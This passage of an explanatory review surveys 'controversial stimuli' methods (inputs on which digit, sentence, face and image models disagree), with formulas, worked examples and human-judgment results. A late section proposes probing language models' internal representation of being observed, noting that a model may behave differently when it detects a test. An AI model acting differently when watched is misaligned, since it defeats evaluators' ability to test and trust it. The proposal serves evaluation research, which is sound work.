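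An optimisation program then chose ten sentence pairs for each of the 36 model pairs. In each sentence pair, the first sentence had to rank as low as possible under one model but at or above the median under the other, and the second sentence had to do the reverse. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 gave them log probabilities of −50.72 and −32.26, so it rated the second as much more likely (values closer to zero mean higher probability). ELECTRA, a network trained to spot replaced words, rated the first as more likely, with values of −38.54 and −58.26.

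A corpus contains only a tiny fraction of possible sentences, so the researchers also wrote a program to construct new ones. An image search can make a pixel 1% brighter, but there is no word 1% of the way from "understand" to "kiss". The program therefore tried whole words. Starting from a natural sentence n, it looked for a sentence s that had

the lowest possible log p(s) under model R, subject to log p(s) ≥ log p(n) under model K.

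The new sentence had to be less likely than the original under R and at least as likely under K. The program chose one of the eight word positions and searched a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that most reduced the sentence's probability under R while still meeting the condition for K. It then moved to another position, and stopped after eight attempts in a row without improvement.

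One published example began with "This is why I will never understand boys". The program, with the 2-gram model as R and RoBERTa as K, ended with "This is why I will never kiss boys". The log probabilities were:

| Sentence ending | 2-gram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| "never understand boys" | −103.11 | −46.88 |
| "never kiss boys" | −107.91 | −46.75 |

If these are natural logarithms, the change made the sentence about 120 times less likely under the 2-gram model and about 14% more likely under RoBERTa. The 2-gram model considers only pairs of neighbouring words, so its whole drop of 4.80 comes from the two pairs that include the new word, which follows "never" and precedes "boys".

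The researchers then swapped the models' roles and started again from the same natural sentence. For instance, starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the program first produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which is less likely than the original under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA. With the roles swapped, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which is less likely than the original under ELECTRA but not under GPT-2. The two new sentences form a controversial pair because the second is more likely than the first under GPT-2 but less likely under ELECTRA.

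For models like RoBERTa, calculating the probability of even one sentence takes a lot of computation. These models fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so they have no natural order for multiplying the word probabilities. Golan and colleagues averaged the log probability over 100 random orders. Trying every word in the vocabulary this way would have taken too long, so they predicted which replacements were promising and stopped trying words at a position after five did not help.

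A popular shortcut that takes less computation adds up the log probability of each word given all the others. To compare the two calculations, the researchers applied both to the same network, treated them as rival models and searched for sentences on which they conflicted. With RoBERTa, the shortcut gave −21.86 to "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub" and −71.13 to "In most other high priority packages were affected". The averaging method reversed the order, giving −164.70 and −61.60. The shortcut can score long words too highly because the network splits them into pieces, and each piece is easy to guess from the rest. On randomly paired natural sentences, the shortcut had matched people's choices at least as well as the averaging method. A search for disagreement can therefore find conflicts that come from how researchers calculate an output, and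 they should check for this before attributing a conflict to the model.

### What a failed search means

Some searches for conflicting digits never reached 0.75. Golan and colleagues point out that no controversial image exists if two models assign the same regions of image space to the two digits. Alternatively, such images may exist but the search got stuck, because gradient ascent follows only the local slope and can stop at a local maximum even when there is a higher one elsewhere.

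A successful search is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. An image that scores 0.85 proves that the models disagree, however the search found it. Wang and Simoncelli likewise say that a positive result from their method needs no caveat, while a negative one may be uninformative. The word-by-word search has the same weakness, since the strength of the conflict it reached depended on the starting sentence. Starting sentences that were less likely than average tended to produce stronger conflicts.

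A few checks help to tell the two explanations apart. The simplest is to restart from different noise or use another optimiser. Researchers can also drop one model and try to turn noise into an image that the other confidently labels a 7. If even that fails, the optimiser is probably at fault, since a working digit classifier should label some image a 7. Golan and colleagues recommend starting from noise partly because some networks have gradients that give the search no useful direction. When the search starts from noise, it then obviously fails to reach any confident label, which is unlikely to be mistaken for robustness. Researchers can also run the same search on two models known to differ slightly. If it misses that difference, its failure on the real pair is little evidence that those models agree.

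A failure to find conflicts is easier to interpret when the collection of inputs is fixed, because the researcher can check every item. If none of n inputs sampled at random from a source produces a conflict, the rate of conflicts in that source is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 300,000 inputs, this bound is one in 100,000. It applies only to that source, so other kinds of input may still produce conflicts.

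### How the cost grows

Each search takes one pair of models and assigns a different label to each. M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and K labels can be assigned to a pair in K(K − 1) ways. The nine digit classifiers and ten labels therefore required 36 × 90 = 3,240 searches, and a tenth classifier would have added 810. With 1,000 labels, a common number for photo classifiers, a single pair of models would need 999,000 searches. Golan and colleagues suggest searching only a sample of the combinations.

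Because participants' time was also limited, the researchers chose 20 of the up to 90 images for each pair of digit models. They balanced the selection so that each digit was each model's target exactly twice. Each participant still had 720 controversial images to judge.

Selecting from a fixed collection scales better, because each model has to score each item only once. Ma's *Group MAD Competition* compared 16 models of image quality on 94,880 distorted images. This takes about 1.5 million scores, which can be reused for all 120 pairs of models, and adding a new model requires only 94,880 more. However, the conflicts can be no stronger than those already in the collection.

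Finding conflicting inputs also takes more work when models predict many outputs at once. A model of the brain's response to sound may have to predict hundreds or thousands of separate measurements, too many to design a new sound for each. Skrill (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness*, instead constructed sounds on which two models' predictions conflict across a whole sensory system.

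## Finding pairs on which the models' internal representations conflict

Two models can give the same answer to every input and still represent the inputs differently. To find such differences, researchers look for pairs of inputs whose representations are close together in one model and far apart in the other. As with outputs, they need a score for the conflict and a way to increase it, but the score now depends on two inputs instead of one.

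### Why the comparison needs two pairs

Distances let researchers compare models whose units don't correspond, but each model has its own scale. A distance of 9 may be large in one model and small in another. Researchers can instead take two pairs of inputs and compare which pair is further apart in each model, which doesn't depend on the scale.

Suppose pair P shows a spaniel in a garden and a fox in the same garden, while pair Q shows the spaniel in the garden and the same spaniel in snow. These invented distances illustrate the smallest possible conflict:

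| | Pair P (different animals) | Pair Q (different backgrounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 4 |
| Model B | 20 | 70 |

Model A represents the two stimuli in pair P as further apart than the two in pair Q, and model B does the reverse. Doubling all of B's activations, or listing them in another order, would not remove this conflict.

Larger comparisons use representational similarity analysis, which collects the distances between all pairs of inputs into one table per model and then correlates the tables. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models reading the same sentences, and calculates the similarity of models A and B as

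ρ(D_A, D_B),

where D_A and D_B list each model's distances and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which depends only on their order. A hundred sentences give 4,950 distances per model, so a high correlation can hide many reversed pairs of pairs. A search for controversial stimuli tries to find or create such reversals.

### The search in the face study

Guo and colleagues designed their search around the task that their participants would do later, which was to arrange six pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Each set of stimuli contained 144 faces, grouped into 72 pairs and then into 12 trials of six pairs. The researchers wanted the six networks to predict different orders within the trials. They proceeded as follows:

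1. Generate 144 random faces and group them into pairs and trials.
2. Show the faces to two instances of each network, the data-generating instance and the reference instance, and record the activations.
3. For each pair, calculate the squared distance between the two faces' activations by subtracting them unit by unit, squaring the differences and adding them up.
4. Within each trial, correlate the six distances from one network's data-generating instance with the six from its own reference instance, then with those from each rival's reference instance. Average each correlation over the 12 trials.
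5. Subtract the best rival's average correlation from the network's own.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with every network as the source of the data, and combine the results into one score, called the utility.
7. Change all the faces slightly in the direction that raises the utility, and return to step 2.

The utility of a set of faces is

U = average over m of f[ψ(m, m) − max ψ(m, m′)].

Here ψ(m, m) is how well network m's reference instance predicts the distances from its data-generating instance. The maximum over all rivals m′ is how well the best rival predicts the same distances. If the formula left out ψ(m, m), the search would only make the networks' predictions as different as possible, and it might choose faces on which two instances of the same network also disagree.

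The function f is f(x) = −e^(−10x), where x is the network's advantage over its best rival. For example, if the network's own correlation is 0.7:

| Best rival's correlation | Advantage x | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.1 | −2.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.002 |

Raising x from −0.1 to 0.1 adds 2.35 to f, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 adds only 0.37. The search therefore concentrates on networks that the analysis would still confuse with a rival. Suppose one set of faces gives two networks advantages of 0.6 and −0.1, and a second set gives both an advantage of 0.25. The average advantage is the same, but f averages −1.36 for the first set and −0.08 for the second. The search selects the second set, which would allow the analysis to identify both networks correctly.

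Guo and colleagues used Pearson's correlation during the search and Spearman's when they analysed people's answers. Spearman's correlation stays the same until two pairs swap ranks, so it gives the search no slope to follow. Pearson's changes smoothly, but one extreme pair can dominate it. For instance, if two networks predict the distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100 and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 100, Pearson's correlation is above 0.99 and Spearman's is −0.14. A set that scores well during the search could therefore do worse in the final analysis, so they checked the finished sets with Spearman's.

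### Sixteen layers per network

Each network has 16 layers with adjustable weights, and each layer has its own representational geometry. Nobody knew in advance which layer would best match people's judgments. If the researchers had treated all 96 layers as separate candidates, much of the search would have gone into separating neighbouring layers of the same network, which usually have similar geometries.

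They instead treated the layer as unknown. Each layer of each network served in turn as the source of the data. The utility then compared the best match among the 16 layers of the same network's reference instance with the best match among the 80 layers of the five rival networks. The search therefore had to separate each layer from every layer of the other networks, but not from other layers of the same network.

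Guo and colleagues drew a map that places layers with similar predictions close together. The early layers of different networks lay near one another when the faces were random. With controversial faces, every layer was clearly separated from all the layers of other networks, and only layers within the same network were still easy to confuse. This design suits a comparison of whole networks, but a researcher who wants to know where in the computation two models diverge would have to treat each layer as a separate candidate.

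### Keeping the faces natural

The program changed pixels indirectly, by adjusting the numbers that a face generator turns into a picture of a face. Guo and colleagues used two generators. The Basel Face Model builds a three-dimensional head from 199 numbers for shape and 199 for surface colouring, and lets the researcher set the pose and lighting. StyleGAN3, a neural network, produces faces that look like photographs but offers no separate control over pose or background.

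The researchers used the Basel Face Model to make one group of stimuli with all heads facing forward and another with varied poses. In the varied group, the two heads in each pair faced directions 45 degrees apart, and all six pairs in a trial had the same two viewpoints. Pictures of similar faces then differ in most of their pixels, so a network that relies on raw pixels should predict a different order for the pairs than one that relies on head shape.

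An unrestricted search quickly produced caricatures because it pushed the most influential settings far from the average face. The researchers therefore calculated each setting α from an unrestricted number α′ as α = 2 tanh(α′), which keeps α between −2 and 2 standard deviations. This limit applies to each setting separately, so a face with all 398 settings near their limits would still be about twice as far from the average face as a typical random one.

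StyleGAN3's settings have no such simple boundary between faces and other images. Guo and colleagues instead used a face detector, and added to the utility the average logarithm of the probability that each image contained a face. If the detector gives every image a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 0.01, and if it gives every image 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. But a single image with a probability of 0.001 adds only about 0.05 to the penalty when the other 143 images have a probability of 1. The detector also checks only whether a face is present, so an odd-looking face may pass. The researchers therefore inspected the finished sets by eye too.

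People also don't all look at exactly the same point of a picture. To allow for this, the program gave the reference instances ten slightly shifted copies of each face at every step and averaged the utility, so faces that separated the networks only at one exact position would have scored poorly. The search stopped after at most 1,000 steps.

### Checking the sets before anyone sees them

The held-out instances then served as simulated participants. Each of their 96 layers in turn generated a set of distances, and the analysis was meant to identify the network they came from. The identification was correct if some layer of that network's reference instance matched the distances better than any layer of any other network did. Chance accuracy was one in six.

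Real judgments are noisy, so the researchers added random noise to the distances and repeated the test 1,000 times per layer at each noise level. A noise level of 1 means the noise is as large as the usual spread of that layer's distances within a trial of random faces.

The controversial faces did better than the random ones on this test, which Guo and colleagues also used to choose which 12 of every 36 sets to keep. For comparison, they used the random sets from which those 12 searches started, so each controversial set is paired with its faces as they were before the search changed them. Because they chose the 12 by how well the controversial sets did, the recovery rates are probably somewhat higher than a typical new search would produce. The choice used no human data, so the researchers could not have picked sets to suit people's answers.

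The utility function first appeared in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, the 2022 precursor of this study. That paper's simulations also included a third kind of set, similar to what a careful experimenter might design by hand. In each trial, one pair showed identical faces, one showed faces as different as the generator allowed, and the other four were evenly spaced in between. The correct network was easier to recover from the controversial set than from the random set or this third set, especially with noise. Spreading the pairs over a wide range of differences makes people's answers more consistent without making the networks disagree.

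Like the search for conflicting digits, this one can stop at a local maximum, so the researchers call their sets "optimized" rather than "optimal". The search also requires the generator, the networks and the utility to have usable gradients. The precursor suggests an alternative, evolutionary algorithms, which change stimuli at random and keep the improvements.

### Sensitivity to small changes

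The distances discussed so far are between clearly different inputs. Two models may agree on all of these distances and still respond differently to a slight change in one image, such as a faint pattern added to the sky. Researchers call the distances between different inputs the global geometry of a representation, and the way the representation responds to small changes in one input its local geometry.

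They measure local geometry with Fisher information, a statistical measure of how well noisy responses reveal a small change in what caused them. Suppose that a model turns an image into a list of activations, and that every activation carries the same amount of random noise. Let J be the table of how fast each activation changes when each pixel becomes brighter. The Fisher information is then the matrix

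I = JᵀJ,

and the model's sensitivity to a small change ε in the image is

d(ε) = √(εᵀ I ε).

This is how far the activations move when the image changes by ε. For example, a model of two-pixel images might have I = diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 then moves the activations by 0.2, while brightening the second by the same amount moves them by 0.1. If people resembled this model, they would notice a change in the first pixel at half the size needed in the second.

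Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, looked for the image changes that a single model is most and least sensitive to. These are the eigenvectors of the matrix I with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector e satisfies I e = λe, where the eigenvalue λ is the square of the model's sensitivity to e. The matrix for a photograph is too big to store, but a computer can multiply it by an image without storing it. The program starts with random noise, then repeatedly multiplies it by I and rescales it until only the change the model is most sensitive to remains.

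The researchers then showed ten people photographs with and without these changes and measured how strong each change had to be for people to notice it 75% of the time. The researchers tested six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, and early layers predicted what people noticed better than later ones.

In another experiment, Berardino and colleagues trained several models to predict people's ratings of distorted images. A general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86 with ratings not used in training, slightly above the 0.82 reached by a model of early visual processing with only 12 parameters. But the changes that the smaller model predicted would be most and least noticeable matched what people noticed far better than the larger network's did.

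### Changes on which two models disagree most

The extremes of one model may not separate it from another. Suppose that models A and B have

I_A = diag(16, 9, 4, 1) and I_B = diag(16, 4, 9, 1).

Both models are most sensitive to the first pixel and least sensitive to the fourth, so their eigen-distortions are identical. The models differ only in their sensitivity to the two middle pixels.

Zhou, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, solved this problem by looking for the changes that make the ratio of the two models' predictions as large and as small as possible. In terms of Fisher information, the ratio is

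(εᵀ I_A ε) / (εᵀ I_B ε).

In the example, it is 1 for the first and fourth pixels, 9/4 for the second and 4/9 for the third, so the search picks the second and third pixels. The resulting changes are called generalised eigen-distortions.

This approach greatly reduces the testing needed. Zhou and colleagues estimate that measuring one person's sensitivity to all possible changes in a 100-by-100-pixel image would take about 10,000 hours, even under favourable assumptions. With the two most informative changes, the person only has to say which is easier to see, and that one answer is enough to compare the models on that image. The result may differ from image to image, so they recommend repeating the question with many images and counting how often each model's prediction is right.

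Zhou and colleagues also show that similarity scores based on global geometry can miss such differences. They constructed three simple codes for a stimulus that varies along one dimension. One common score rated one pair of codes as identical, although the two codes predicted different abilities to tell stimuli apart. It rated another pair as almost completely different, although their predictions were the same.

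### Principal distortions

Testing a separate pair of changes for every pair of models soon becomes impractical as the number of models grows. Ten models form 45 pairs, which would require 90 changes per image. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a single pair of changes for the whole group.

They begin with a measure of how strongly two changes u and v separate models A and B:

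m(A, B) = | log[d_A(u)/d_A(v)] − log[d_B(u)/d_B(v)] |.

Each logarithm compares a model's sensitivity to u with its sensitivity to v. If one model is ten times as sensitive as another to everything, the factor of ten cancels out, so the measure reflects only how each model divides its sensitivity between the two changes.

Take I_A = diag(4, 1) and I_B = diag(1, 4). The table compares two possible choices of u and v, all of length 1.

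| Change | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|
| u = first pixel only | 2 | 1 |
| v = second pixel only | 1 | 2 |
| **Log ratio** | **log 2** | **−log 2** |
| u = both pixels brighter | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| v = first brighter, second darker | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| **Log ratio** | **0** | **0** |

Changing one pixel at a time separates the models by log 2 + log 2 = log 4, or about 1.39. The diagonal changes do not separate them, because each model is equally sensitive to both. An experimenter who tested only the diagonal changes would conclude that the models were the same.

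The principal distortions of a group of models are the two changes that maximise the variance of the log ratios across the models. The name refers to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. After testing the two changes on people, researchers can drop the models that fit the results worst and calculate a new pair for the rest. Feather and colleagues note that if each round removes half of the models, narrowing N models to one takes about 2 log₂ N changes, or eight for 16 models.

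They tried the method on AlexNet and ResNet50, two older image classifiers. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured or high-contrast parts of a picture, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth areas such as a plain wall. This difference held on average over 100 photographs, and again with three instances of each network that had different random starts.

The method can also suggest which aspect of a model's design matters most. The principal distortions still separated the two architectures when Feather and colleagues added versions trained on images with altered textures, but they separated the models by training when the added versions were trained to resist adversarial examples. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the resistant networks were more sensitive to smooth changes in colour and shading.

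The results apply only to extremely small changes, and a strongly nonlinear model may respond differently to a change that is large enough to see. They also depend on the assumption that every activation is equally noisy, which is not true of neurons in the brain. Feather and colleagues compared some of the distorted images by eye but did not run an experiment with human participants.

Local geometry sometimes reveals more than global geometry, but not always. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) compared the two for identifying areas of the visual cortex from their responses to striped patterns. In one comparison, Fisher information, a local measure, identified the correct area 45.8% of the time, against 28.8% for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used global similarity score. In another, CKA was slightly ahead, at 48.3% against 46.6%.

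### When equivalent models produce a conflict

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when the inputs have a symmetry, the distances in two models can conflict even if the models can do the same things. A symmetry is a change, such as rotation, that leaves the overall collection of inputs the same.

Their simplest example has four artificial neurons that respond to compass directions. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and these four directions are 90 degrees apart. A neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and its own direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. The four directions can be rotated together by any angle φ. A suitable readout can recover the input direction perfectly whatever φ is, so the codes produced by different values of φ are equally useful for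 any task that treats all directions alike.

The distances nevertheless depend on φ. Consider the directions 0°, 45° and 90°:

| Starting angle φ | Squared distance, 0° to 45° | Squared distance, 45° to 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 67.5° | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The two codes put the pairs in opposite orders, each by a factor of two. A search for controversial pairs could select these inputs even though the codes differ only in where the arrangement starts.

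The effect also appears in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character, with a random starting angle for each network. The similarity between two networks' representations, measured by CKA, fell steeply as their starting angles moved apart (a correlation of −0.91). The starting angle had no clear effect on how well the networks reconstructed the images.

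Adding neurons narrows the range over which the similarity of two inputs can vary. For the compass code with n neurons, that range is at most (2/n) tan(π/n) if n is a multiple of four and each neuron still covers half the circle. The limit is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.10 for eight. But a large network may not use all its neurons independently. In some training runs, 15 neurons lined up in just four directions, and the variation returned.

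The starting angle matters if a task treats some directions as special, as reading does with upright letters. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that distances in three standard image models changed when they rotated the starting image, but they do not claim that those differences are functionally irrelevant. Nor do they argue against comparing distances.

The utility function used for the faces offers some protection. If the arrangement varies at random between instances of the same network, the two instances will often disagree about the affected pairs, which lowers ψ(m, m) and moves the search towards other inputs. The two instances may have similar arrangements by chance, so using more instances would make the protection more reliable.

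A set of inputs that separates geometries may be poor at showing which part of one representation corresponds to which part of another. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) compared different sets of nine colours using 93 representations. A set designed to separate three candidate geometries did about as well as a random set at identifying these correspondences. The set designed to identify correspondences did not separate the representations.

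### Selecting single inputs by how far models disperse

Checking every pair in a large collection takes many calculations, since 100,000 images form about five billion pairs. It would help to know which individual images are likely to cause disagreement, and Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) score each image for this in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*.

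The method resembles laying several hand-drawn maps of the same country on top of one another. After you turn, flip and resize the maps so that the towns line up as well as possible, most towns lie close together, but some still lie in a different place on each map. Here each image is a town, and each model's representation is a map. The program rescales all the representations to the same overall size, rotates them to fit a shared average map, and measures how far image j in model i lies from its average position:

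r_ij = ‖(N_i T_i)_j − (N_joint)_j‖.

N_i is model i's representation of all the images, T_i is the rotation and N_joint is the average map. The dispersion of image j is the average of r_ij over the models. The program only rotates and rescales the representations, so it preserves the relative distances between images within each model.

Hosseini and colleagues applied this to four differently trained vision models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. They compared the geometry of the vision models' representations of the pictures with that of language models' representations of the captions. The geometries matched up to twice as well for pictures with low dispersion as for pictures with high dispersion or random ones.

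Dispersion partly generalizes to models that weren't used to calculate it. When the researchers left out one vision model and calculated dispersion from the other three, the scores predicted how far the omitted model would deviate from the average map of those three, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. The effects are real but modest, so a picture on which three models disagree will not necessarily make a fourth deviate from them.

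A researcher could use dispersion to shortlist images. The 300 most dispersed images in a collection form fewer than 45,000 pairs, few enough to compare them all. The shortlist would not show which pairs conflict, because an image may be far from its average position for many reasons, including one unusual model. It would also miss images that are stable on the overall map but have their closest neighbours in a different order.

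### How the search could work with language models

Nobody appears to have published a search of this kind for language models, so the procedure below is a proposal. Parts of it already exist. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* compares distances between sentences across models and tests which sentence properties support agreement, which is different from searching for prompts that make two models disagree.

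Overall distances between prompts mix many differences, such as topic, length and tone. An evaluator who cares about one concept could measure only the part of the distance that relates to it. Take the concept of being observed, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write matched prompts that differ in whether someone is observing the conversation.
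2. Record each model's activations at the same point, such as the last token before its answer begins.
3. For each model, subtract the average activation for the unobserved prompts from the average for the observed ones. Scale the result to length 1 to get a direction w.
4. Check on new prompts that w separates the two kinds in both models.
5. Give each prompt x a score s(x) = w · a(x), where a(x) is the activation and the dot stands for the inner product.
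6. Calculate the distance between prompts x and y as [s(x) − s(y)]².
7. Search for sets of prompt pairs with a high utility, using the same function as for the faces.

Each model gets its own direction, so the models' units don't have to correspond. The invented scores below show a possible conflict.

| Prompt | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request to summarise a report | 0.1 | 0.3 |
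| The same, with a notice that staff may read the conversation | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| The same, with an obviously made-up company name | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Adding the notice moves the prompt by a squared distance of 4.0 in model A and 0.25 in model B. Adding the made-up name moves it by 0.36 in A and 2.25 in B. The models therefore rank the two pairs in opposite order by distance, which would suggest that A's representation of being observed responds mainly to explicit statements, while B's responds mainly to signs that the situation is artificial.

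Squaring hides whether a change raised or lowered the score, so the evaluator should also keep the signed differences. The observed prompts determine the direction's sign, so two prompts are enough for a conflict. In the table, the prompt with the notice scores higher than the one with the made-up name under model A, but lower under model B.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) supports comparing the strength of a concept across models. The researchers told models to think about something, such as aquariums, while writing an unrelated sentence, and measured how strongly the concept appeared in their activations. It was above the baseline in every model, and in most models it was above the baseline even when they were told not to think about it. A prompt that says nobody is watching might therefore raise the score for being observed just because it mentions watching.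 The evaluator would need some prompts that describe unobserved situations and mention observation, and some that describe them without mentioning it.

The search would have to work with whole words, as in the earlier study of sentence pairs, or select prompts from a large stock. A third language model could replace the face detector by rejecting prompts to which it assigns too low a probability. Because no human has to sort the prompts, trials of six pairs are unnecessary, and each prompt can appear in many pairs. The distances that share a prompt then tend to rise and fall together, and *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* recommends correlation measures that correct for this.

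The utility and the recovery test would again need three instances of each model, such as those produced by repeated fine-tuning runs. The evaluator should then repeat the measurement along an unrelated direction, such as one for aquariums. If the models conflict just as strongly along that direction, the prompts have probably exposed a general difference between the models, and the original conflict would be weak evidence that they represent being observed differently.

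## What the pairs revealed when people and brains were the judges

To find out which of two conflicting models better matches people, researchers have asked volunteers to rate controversial images, choose between sentences and sort faces. A few groups have also recorded brain activity.

### Digits and small photographs

In their 2020 image study, Golan and colleagues compared nine digit classifiers. Six were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to assign labels to images. Two were generative, meaning they had learned what images of each digit look like and labeled a new image as the digit most likely to have produced it. The ninth labeled an image as the digit from which it could best reconstruct that image.

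Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary test digits. For each image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could give several digits a high rating or reject them all. The researchers correlated each model's probabilities with each person's ratings.

A generative model called Analysis by Synthesis matched people's judgments best. Three models came next: the other generative model, the reconstruction model, and one of the two networks with adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network). The other five discriminative networks did significantly worse.

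The images help explain this ranking. When the search looked for images on which two ordinary discriminative networks disagreed, the result usually looked meaningless to people, so neither network matched human judgments. One of these networks had also been trained on images without digits, yet it still detected digits in meaningless patterns. When the search looked for images on which a discriminative network and a generative one disagreed, people almost always saw the digit that the generative model detected.

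Ten small discriminative networks, one per digit, matched people no better than a single discriminative network did, so Analysis by Synthesis probably does not owe its success to having a separate network for each digit. The model also kept its advantage when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

For the photographs, the researchers compared seven models on 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. They ran the experiment twice, with 30 new people and a new batch of controversial images each time, and the results were almost identical. JEM-20, a hybrid trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is, did best overall. It beat a discriminative network with the same architecture, so architecture does not explain its lead. However, it also adjusts each image in 20 small steps before classifying it, so the lead may not come from training alone. The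 simpler of the two generative models, which had come second on digits, came last on photographs.

No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment, and some lower-ranked models did better than the top ones on ordinary images. The discriminative networks predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits better than either generative model did. On ordinary photographs, the best model was a discriminative network pretrained on a much larger photo collection. On the controversial photographs alone, JEM-20 was not significantly better than the two adversarially trained networks.

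About 88% of the images in each experiment were controversial, and a different mix could therefore have changed the overall rankings, including which model won. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include a generative element, but they point out that a true model of human vision would have won on every kind of image. They tested only one trained instance of each model, so quirks of individual networks may also have affected the scores.

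### Sentences

In the sentence experiment, published in 2023, Golan and colleagues tested nine language models against the choices of 100 native English speakers. The participants formed ten groups of ten, and each group saw its own set of sentence pairs.

On randomly paired Reddit sentences, no model was significantly better than any other at predicting which sentence people would choose. Even the 2-gram model, which uses only neighbouring words, did quite well. On controversial pairs of human-written sentences, many differences between models were significant. GPT-2 beat every model except RoBERTa, and the 2-gram model did worst.

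The random pairs separated the models less well even though the sample was larger. The researchers scored each model on 90 random pairs but on only 80 controversial pairs of human-written sentences, the ones selected to make that model disagree with another. Any two models usually ranked the sentences in a random pair in the same order, so only about 14 of the 90 pairs could help tell those two models apart. The lack of a significant difference on the random pairs is therefore weak evidence that the models were equally good.

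Pairs of synthetic sentences, built word by word by a program, separated the models even further. The 2-gram, 3-gram and simple recurrent models fell far below 50%, so people usually chose the sentence these models rated less likely. Only GPT-2 was not significantly below the noise ceiling.

Another comparison also exposed GPT-2's weaknesses. People chose between a natural sentence and a synthetic version that a model had rated at least as likely. All nine models scored below chance on these pairs because people systematically preferred the natural sentence. Even a weak rival model could guide the search to sentences that revealed a strong model's errors.

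GPT-2, the overall winner, also lost some individual contests. For example, all ten people who judged the pair about rust and Vernon Roche chose the sentence about rust, which ELECTRA had favoured and GPT-2 had not.

These failures contrast with an earlier report that GPT-2 could explain nearly all the explainable variation in brain responses to natural sentences. Golan and colleagues suggest that the earlier researchers may have missed GPT-2's shortcomings because they fitted its activations to the brain data and tested it only on natural sentences.

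Random pairs can even favour the wrong candidate. The popular shortcut for calculating sentence probabilities did slightly better on random pairs than the researchers' own averaging method. But when 30 other people judged 120 pairs on which the two methods disagreed, the averaging method matched their choices much better.

The experiment used only eight-word English sentences. The models also differed in architecture, training task and training text, so the results don't show why GPT-2 did best. All nine models, including GPT-2 from 2019, have long been superseded. Researchers have since compared newer transformers, including Llama 3, with brain scans of people reading sentences that use the same words in different roles. The transformers matched the brain data poorly, and worse than models that explicitly encode who did what to whom. But the researchers wrote those sentences by hand, and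 nobody appears to have repeated the search for controversial sentences with today's leading models and human judges.

### Faces

Guo and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 864 participants and 72 sets of faces. Half the sets were random and half were controversial, and 12 people judged each set. Participants saw every trial twice, and each time they placed its six pairs on a vertical scale from "same person" to the most dissimilar pair.

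The six networks had learned these tasks:

- **Identification:** two networks learned to recognise individuals, one from photographs and one from synthetic faces.
- **Autoencoding:** two networks learned to compress and reconstruct faces, again one from photographs and one from synthetic faces.
- **Inverse rendering:** one network learned to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a synthetic face.
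- **Object categorisation:** one network learned to label everyday objects in photographs.

For each trial, the researchers calculated the rank correlation r between a network's order and a participant's. They then converted it to Fisher's z, which stretches the scale near 1 and −1:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

A gap of 0.07 in z is about the difference between correlations of 0.30 and 0.36, and a gap of 0.31 is about the difference between 0.30 and 0.55. A perfect match would give an infinite z, so the researchers capped it at about 7.3. If a network's order differs from the participant's only by a swap of two neighbouring pairs, z is about 1.8. The average gaps therefore give a lot of weight to trials that a network gets exactly right.

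The six networks form 15 pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs differed significantly on synthetic faces and how far the best network was ahead of the worst.

| Synthetic faces | Random sets | Controversial sets |
|---|---|---|
| All facing forward | 0 of 15 pairs; gap of 0.06 | 9 of 15 pairs; gap of 0.26 |
| Varied poses | 7 of 15 pairs; gap of 0.10 | 14 of 15 pairs; gap of 0.32 |

With random forward-facing faces, the experiment could not separate any two networks. With controversial ones, the two networks trained for identification and autoencoding on synthetic faces did worse than the other four. When poses varied, the gap between the inverse-rendering network and the autoencoder trained on synthetic faces grew from 0.07 on random sets to 0.31 on controversial ones.

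Random sets of photorealistic faces separated the networks without any optimisation. The identification network trained on photographs beat all five others on these sets. On controversial sets, it and the object network both beat the other four.

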